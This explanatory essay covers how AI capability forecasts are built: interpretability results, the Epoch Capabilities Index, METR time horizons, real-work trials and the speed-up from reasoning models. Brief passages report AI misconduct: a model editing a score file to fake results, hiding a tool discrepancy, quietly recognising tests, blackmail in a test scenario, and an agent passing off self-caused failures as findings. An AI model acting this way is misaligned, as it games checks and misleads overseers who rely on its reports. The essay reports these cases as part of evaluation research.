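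The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but its response also repeats every 10 numbers, like the waves in the trigonometric method. Enough such neurons could together form a procedure that works for all two-digit numbers. Describing the individual neurons doesn't establish whether that procedure would also work for ten-digit numbers.

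Newer models show similar mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum, but rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Circuit tracing showed that it had already computed an answer while reading the question. A feature for "ends in 91" from that earlier computation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

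Evidence for general procedures is better outside arithmetic. In 2025 Lindsey's team found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote a line that led to it. Fraser-Taliente's team repeated the analysis on Opus 4.6. They edited the description of the activation to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, turned it back into an activation and added the difference to the model's own. The ending of the new line matched the edit about half the time, though some results were clumsy. The plan therefore has some effect on what the model writes, but an edit at one token and one layer evidently doesn't capture all of it.

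Anthropic's researchers found that a model can use one internal representation to answer several kinds of question. They asked a model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time replaced its internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had stored a separate fact for each kind of question, the same edit should not have changed all four answers correctly.

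They then removed the strongest patterns that the Jacobian lens can read. The model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model can apparently have both a flexible procedure and a well-practised habit that bypasses it, so whether it "really understands" Spanish depends on the task.

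Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found evidence against general procedures in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, where they trained a transformer on simulated planetary motion until it predicted positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that matched its answers. If the model had learned Newton's law, force would have been proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas they found were nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems, so the model could predict orbits without having recovered the law that produces them.

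This failure was not inevitable, although LeCun would expect it of a system that only predicts sequences. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead of tokens and added noise to the earlier positions. These models learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When the researchers limited a model's input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force. Small changes in training thus determined which kind of solution the model learned, and measuring prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

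### How much of a model anyone understands

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, started a public argument about how much researchers can understand. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons, the single computing units inside a layer, can be understood even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had largely stopped studying neurons one at a time because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence.

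Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in its design and on weak tools. One neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). When Cammarata retrained the model with modern improvements, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He also found that neurons often develop new uses from old ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

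He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

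His colleagues soon published measurements from another Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they examined, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond strongly to a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Replacing a removed neuron with a simulation based on its description also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The team acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

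It also reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94, that is a rise of 0.056 nats, which, according to the scaling laws, would cancel out the gain from roughly a fourfold increase in training compute. Some of what makes a larger model better than a smaller one could be in the activations that the team removed.

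The critics doubt that being able to read a model's neurons means understanding the model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which develops mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, though he praised the field's "incredible" pace of innovation in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

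Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are estimates of different things. Cammarata counts a neuron as understood if someone can state its main function, and Tigges's team tests whether such a statement predicts the neuron's behaviour. Hilton's figure covers the workings of the whole model, including how neurons combine over many layers to produce an answer. A person could know what every neuron in a model responds to and still be unable to explain how the model found a proof. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Neither percentage comes from an agreed method, but Hilton's standard is closer to what a forecaster needs, because abilities depend on those combinations.

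Larger models may also be harder to explain, even if each neuron is legible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed for each token when each model's loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an explanation of a single prediction would have many more parts.

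### From mechanisms to forecasts

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic set out a framework for studying transformers, which they hoped might help people anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). There is still no published case of a finding about a model's internals helping to forecast a new capability in a frontier model. Researchers discovered induction heads after models could already learn from their prompts, and when they traced how Claude adds and rhymes, they were explaining abilities it already had. Amodei conceded in 2025 that AI as a whole was ahead of efforts to interpret it.

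Developers use these methods mainly to check models during or after training. During its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic saw the model edit a score file instead of improving the system being scored. The Jacobian lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

The same tools can show whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched Opus 4.6's activations for signs that it represented its situation as a test. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its written answers. Recognising a test can change the result. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive but never did. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes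 did. This matters most for forecasts of model behaviour, but anyone extrapolating a score needs to know whether the model would do the same outside the test.

The patterns that the Jacobian lens reads could plausibly show early signs of an ability, because multi-step reasoning collapses without them. Researchers could measure how reliably models of increasing size represent the intermediate steps of a problem, and check whether that reliability improves before the models' answers do. They would then need to publish a prediction for a larger model before training it.

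## How machine performance is compared with human performance

Nobody can score a published prediction unless it specifies what the model has to do. "AI will surpass humans at programming by 2028" leaves open which programming tasks count, which people the model has to beat, how often it has to succeed and how much it may cost. Each of these choices can move the date by months or years.

People differ widely, so a model can beat most of them long before it beats the best. In EBR-bench, frontier models have passed the median of Epoch AI's 13 players but only occasionally match the best one. The success rate matters because a program that writes correct code half the time is useful if someone checks its work but dangerous otherwise. Cost also matters, because an agent that matched a researcher would not necessarily be cheaper than one. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half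 of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued its researchers' use of AI agents in October 2026 at a median of $2,400 per person per day, at the list prices it charges customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000.

### Whether there is a human level to reach

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that there is no single human level for AI to reach. Models are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, and Amodei had noticed by 2023 that they were entering the human range at different times for different tasks. People also work with tools, including AI, so what a person can do keeps changing. Forecasters who predict when models will surpass programmers therefore have to specify whether they mean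 programmers working alone or with an AI agent.

On this view, asking when AI will reach the human level is like asking when machines became more athletic than people. Trains outran people in the nineteenth century, but nobody has yet built a machine that plays football as well as a professional.

Forecasters can reply that they don't need a single human level, because they can choose a specific threshold and predict when models will reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. A contest between a model and a team of trained forecasters could prove them wrong, however "human level" is defined.

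In 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that a person can direct to do clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, the company had met the goal when it published the report on September 6, and it now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition describes the tasks and the people but doesn't specify a success rate or cost. OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed only 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and the definition doesn't establish whether that rate is high enough to qualify.

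### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. Before that, weak models and very weak models all score near zero, and afterwards good models and excellent ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, introduced the method, using about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. In its basic form, each score follows

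score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. This logistic curve equals 50% when C equals D. For example, two benchmarks might both have an α of 1, with D = 0 for the easy one and D = 4 for the hard one.

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1% |
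| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy benchmark separates the first two models well but hardly separates the last two, and the hard one does the opposite. Epoch searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

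The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but it scores 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

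Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without improving it generally, and that few benchmarks capture the complexity of real work. A more basic obstacle to estimating when models reach human-level performance is that the fit includes models and benchmarks but no people. Epoch could have people take the tests, but it would have to decide which people to choose. No one is an expert in everything that 40 benchmarks cover, so a "human expert" on this scale would have to be a team of specialists.

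### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, starts from people instead. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software and research tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time.
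4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and H is the 50% horizon. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which fall by β each time the task length doubles.

Suppose β is 0.6 and H is 40 hours, a working week. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the task has to be shorter by a factor of 2^2.3, or about 5. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 8 hours.

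| Required success rate | Longest task | Extra wait for 40-hour tasks, if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | None |
| 80% | 8 hours | 8 months |
| 90% | 3.2 hours | 13 months |
| 98% | 27 minutes | 23 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 28 months |

Two forecasters who agree on every measurement could still name dates years apart if one requires a model to succeed 50% of the time and the other requires 99%. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, roughly METR's long-run figure for 2019 to 2025, the gap would be four and a half years.

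The bottom rows are only illustrations. One of the original 2025 paper's main authors has since written about its limits in a piece for METR, warning that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the model's 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

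The same author explains that a 40-hour horizon means the model can replace 40 hours of one person's labour half the time. A common misreading is that the model works by itself for 40 hours, but models usually finish much faster than people do. A manager also can't hand over every task below the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

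On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks to its suite, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year.

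The update also included tasks that a program cannot easily grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

These results show that a model can have a horizon of a week on one kind of task and still fail at another that a specialist might do in a day or two. The choice of people also matters here, because METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and most professional programmers might also fail to produce one that METR would use. The result shows that the models are worse at this task than specialists in AI evaluation, but it doesn't show how they compare with anyone else.

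In a separate assessment, METR (2026) similarly judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, which have a clear test of success, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Differences between fields can be just as large. The METR author reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The claim that AI can do a week's work therefore needs to be limited to self-contained software and research tasks.

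### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Much of the criticism concerns the long tasks, which matter most for the latest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the suite, had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." It explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

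METR's main reply is that the growth rate is much more reliable than any one horizon. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable errors in human times barely change the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this independently by including the uncertainty in human times that METR's analysis leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less reliable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

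If every time horizon is too high by a constant factor of 2.3, models reach each task length 1.2 doublings later than the chart shows. At the current pace, that delays a forecast by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. The METR author reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham: if METR has misjudged the length of the longest tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR replaced its earlier suite of 170 tasks with a suite of 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

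The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR recruited skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. According to METR, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If they took half as long, a horizon of 40 hours in the contractors' time would be 20 hours in theirs. On one group of tasks, METR also allowed the contractors to use language models, which would shorten their times and lower the models' horizons. *weirdml time horizons*, which applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, uses a median AI researcher working without AI as its standard. Both standards are reasonable, but a 40-hour horizon on one chart is not the same achievement as a 40-hour horizon on the other.

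Some evidence also suggests that task length can be a poor guide to difficulty. In a benchmark called SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between what clients had paid for software jobs and how often a model succeeded at them, although pay ought to reflect the hours an engineer needs. A METR researcher says he still doesn't know why.

### Scales without equal units

The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially, so progress looks steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two charts show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures ability in equal units.

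A test can rank people without measuring how far apart their abilities are. Lewis points out that test scores rarely work like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of extra heat wherever it falls on the scale. Someone who gets six questions right in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

The logistic curve determines how far apart models are on the ECI. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis thinks this changes only the details. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. If each new benchmark separated smaller differences in ability than the last, the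 index could keep climbing at the same pace while real progress slowed. Researchers can detect this from the fit only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness, which Lewis finds dubious.

The exponential growth in time horizons comes partly from how the test tasks' human completion times are spaced. If a suite has tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and each model solves one more task than the model before, scores rise by one each time while horizons double. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Lewis also shows that if each additional hour were an equal gain in ability, that step would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

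Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal steps on the logarithmic scale of task length were not equally difficult for AI. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for the best models rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a range that covers most of this easier stretch. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore reflect the tasks used rather than improvements in the models.

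Lewis concedes that games are different. A rating based on wins has real units, because doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. But those units measure only how likely a player is to win, so they don't apply to most work, which has no opponent.

His argument undermines claims that AI is improving exponentially or that one release was twice as big an advance as another. Forecasters can still date a threshold, since that requires only knowing when a model first passes it. Redrawing the axis doesn't change a forecast date either, provided the forecaster redraws the trend line with it. But if the trend looks straight partly because of how people chose the tests, forecasters have less reason to expect it to stay straight once the tests change.

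METR's author concedes part of this. He writes that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complex and take people longer to fix. He also doubts that horizons of months or years have a clear meaning. METR's tasks at the time were all self-contained, whereas most projects that take a person months involve other people, and nobody had decided how much feedback a model should get from a manager during a three-year project.

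### From checkable tasks to real work

Progress on METR's tasks might overstate progress elsewhere because developers can train models on the same kind of automatically scored problem using reinforcement learning. A METR author says evaluators would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies use in training to avoid overestimating real-world ability, which is hard.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) uses internal data to estimate how often agents complete, without anyone stepping in, the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. For comparison, the last column below shows what the earlier worked example would predict for 3-hour and 6-hour tasks, given a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

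| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Success rate implied by a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% |

The agents improved quickly but were still far below what METR's chart would suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Researchers who spoke to OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement. They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, that model's successor.

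In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes from these figures and similar ones from Google that popular forecasts are far too aggressive. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with what the companies had found in practice. The converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Horizons from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, were more than 110 times longer than either company's. He finds that the gap is growing.

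How fast the gap between benchmarks and real work grows matters more than how large it is. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, and horizons double every 3.6 months, performance on real work would trail the benchmark trend by about 18 months. If the gap keeps growing, so does the delay, and we can't use the benchmark trend to predict when models will reach a given horizon on real work.

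The rate of progress in OpenAI's figures depends on the success rate used. If the two bands represent tasks of 3 and 6 hours, METR's type of curve gives a 50% horizon of 54 minutes in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 17. Naam used 80%, and his comparison implies a similar figure for OpenAI, about 12 minutes. A forecaster who used 50% would find progress on real work only somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band.

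One of the three objections Naam lists to his argument is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The long horizons in his comparison are converted from benchmark scores, so any error in the conversion becomes part of the gap. Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. He has little data to test this, and criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI.

The most important objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that has no fix or to use data it can't open. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, and the 80% horizon in the worked example drops from 8 hours to about 1.6. If 20% are impossible, a perfect agent could only just reach 80%, and an imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but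 real work still includes them. A high success rate on real work may therefore be the wrong standard unless people attempt the same tasks, and OpenAI's figures include no success rate for people.

Impossible tasks can explain much of the gap at an 80% success rate, but not all of it at 50%. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the worked example would still predict a success rate of about 77% on tasks of two to four hours, compared with OpenAI's 46%. Other differences probably contribute. METR's tasks have clear goals and need no prior knowledge of a company's code, while OpenAI counts an agent as failing if a researcher has to step in, even briefly. These are real limits on what agents can do unaided, so Naam is right that METR's horizons overstate how much work a company can hand over today. His evidence for slow growth is weaker because it covers only a few months and depends heavily on which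 success rate is used.

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Every task still counted as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

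Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A 65% average can therefore hide a few tasks that are ready for automation and many that are not.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. A record ECI score therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular job well enough for an employer.

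Judgement may not improve at the same pace in every field. Developers struggle to use reinforcement learning when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America. Choosing a research direction is one example, because a research programme may take years to prove worthwhile, while an experiment that finishes in minutes gives a model a clear result to learn from. If models mainly lack quick, clear feedback, their judgement will improve first in fields where experiments are quick and cheap.

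### What would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether gains carry over to real work by drawing tasks at random from work that people at several organisations had planned to do, before anyone considered which tasks suited AI. Software could check some of the results, and experts would need to judge the others. People and models would attempt the same tasks, with the same files and chance to ask questions. Judges would decide whether each result was good enough to use, and they would not be told whether a person or a model had produced it. Researchers would count human failures too, which would reveal the impossible tasks. They would need to report results for typical professionals and leading experts separately.

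Cost would have to include the time people spend helping the agent. An agent that finishes a day's work for $100 saves nothing if an engineer needs a day to check it. METR's author says that using time horizons to estimate how much agents speed up research requires records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the task themselves, perhaps from screen recordings.

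Forecasters need to know how the gap changes over time, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with several generations of models and fresh tasks from the same jobs. If horizons on expert-judged work doubled as fast as those on checkable tasks, forecasters could keep METR's trend and add a fixed delay. If horizons on expert-judged work took twice as long to double, the gap would widen about threefold every year at the current pace, and forecasters would need a separate trend for that work.

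## Why the rate of progress has changed

The main driver of AI progress changed in 2024, which made the earlier trend less reliable for forecasting. Until then, developers had improved their models mostly by pretraining bigger networks on more text. That September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index, the ECI, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. A forecaster who extended the older trend would not have expected the score that Claude Fable 5 reached in June 2026 until the spring of 2029.

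### Locating the break

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90%, and found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The figures of 14 and 6 come from sorting models by type instead of looking for the date when growth changed. Epoch counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven listed exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. It then fits one straight line to the 10 non-reasoning models that set a record for their type, and another to the 13 reasoning models that did.

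The lines differ in height as well as slope. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line starts at 137.3, while the other line is at 132.6, so the first reasoning models added about nine months of progress at the old pace all at once. The earlier analysis used a line that could bend but not jump, and such a line can fit a sudden jump only by steepening too early. This may be why it found a break in April, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model.

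Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the two-line description with seven rivals, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a definite date. For each curve, the analysts:

1. fitted it to the earliest models only (for the ECI, those up to June 2024);
2. used it to predict the scores of models released over the next six months, and measured the error;
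3. added one more model to the data and repeated the process.

The analysts also dropped models one at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. Across three metrics (the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the two separate lines predicted best. Several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so the data show that progress sped up, but not how fast it is growing. The two lines had the benefit of hindsight, because the analysts knew in April 2026 that reasoning models were a separate class, which a forecaster in the summer of 2024 did not.

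The fourth metric, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at this kind of work, but the metric has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore strongest for the work where reinforcement learning is easiest.

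### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

One common way to train a reasoning model is to have it attempt each problem many times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely (with a weight of 0.75) and those in failed attempts less likely (with a weight of −0.25). If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Habits such as checking a step or trying another approach become more common without anyone having to demonstrate them, because attempts that contain them succeed more often.

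The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained network as its ordinary model V3, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretrained model at the time, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 5 points below o1, released two months earlier.

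Reasoning models also use more compute while answering. They may write thousands of tokens before giving a final answer, and they can produce several answers and choose among them. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is about 95%. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check which one succeeded.

*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, whether OpenAI spent the compute on reinforcement learning or on answering. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts.

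A score that cannot exceed 100% has to stop following such a line eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for that training. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 24% at a tenth of M, 40% at M, 56% at ten times M and 59.6% at a hundred times M, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 percentage points.

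Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, but many only changed how quickly the model approached it. With a stable method, the curve fitted to the earlier part of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted the rest. In 2026, Microsoft AI found that gains were roughly proportional to the logarithm of the effort. This is compatible with an S-shaped curve, because the middle of such a curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale.

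Each ceiling is specific to one pretrained model, one training method and one set of problems. A company near the top of its curve can move to a curve with a higher ceiling by changing any of the three. We should expect a single run to flatten, but the best score across all companies may keep rising.

### The slowdown that forecasters expected

METR's January 2026 update showed the time horizons of recent models doubling about every three and a half months, twice as fast as the long-run rate. Some forecasters soon argued that this pace was temporary. They pointed out that until 2024, time horizons and training compute had both grown three- to fourfold a year. Horizons then began growing tenfold a year, but compute growth did not speed up to match. They attributed this to reinforcement learning, which had started as a tiny share of the training budget, so companies could multiply it quickly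 without adding much to the total.

That can't continue for long. Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, while its reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year:

| Year | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 10,000 | Impossible |

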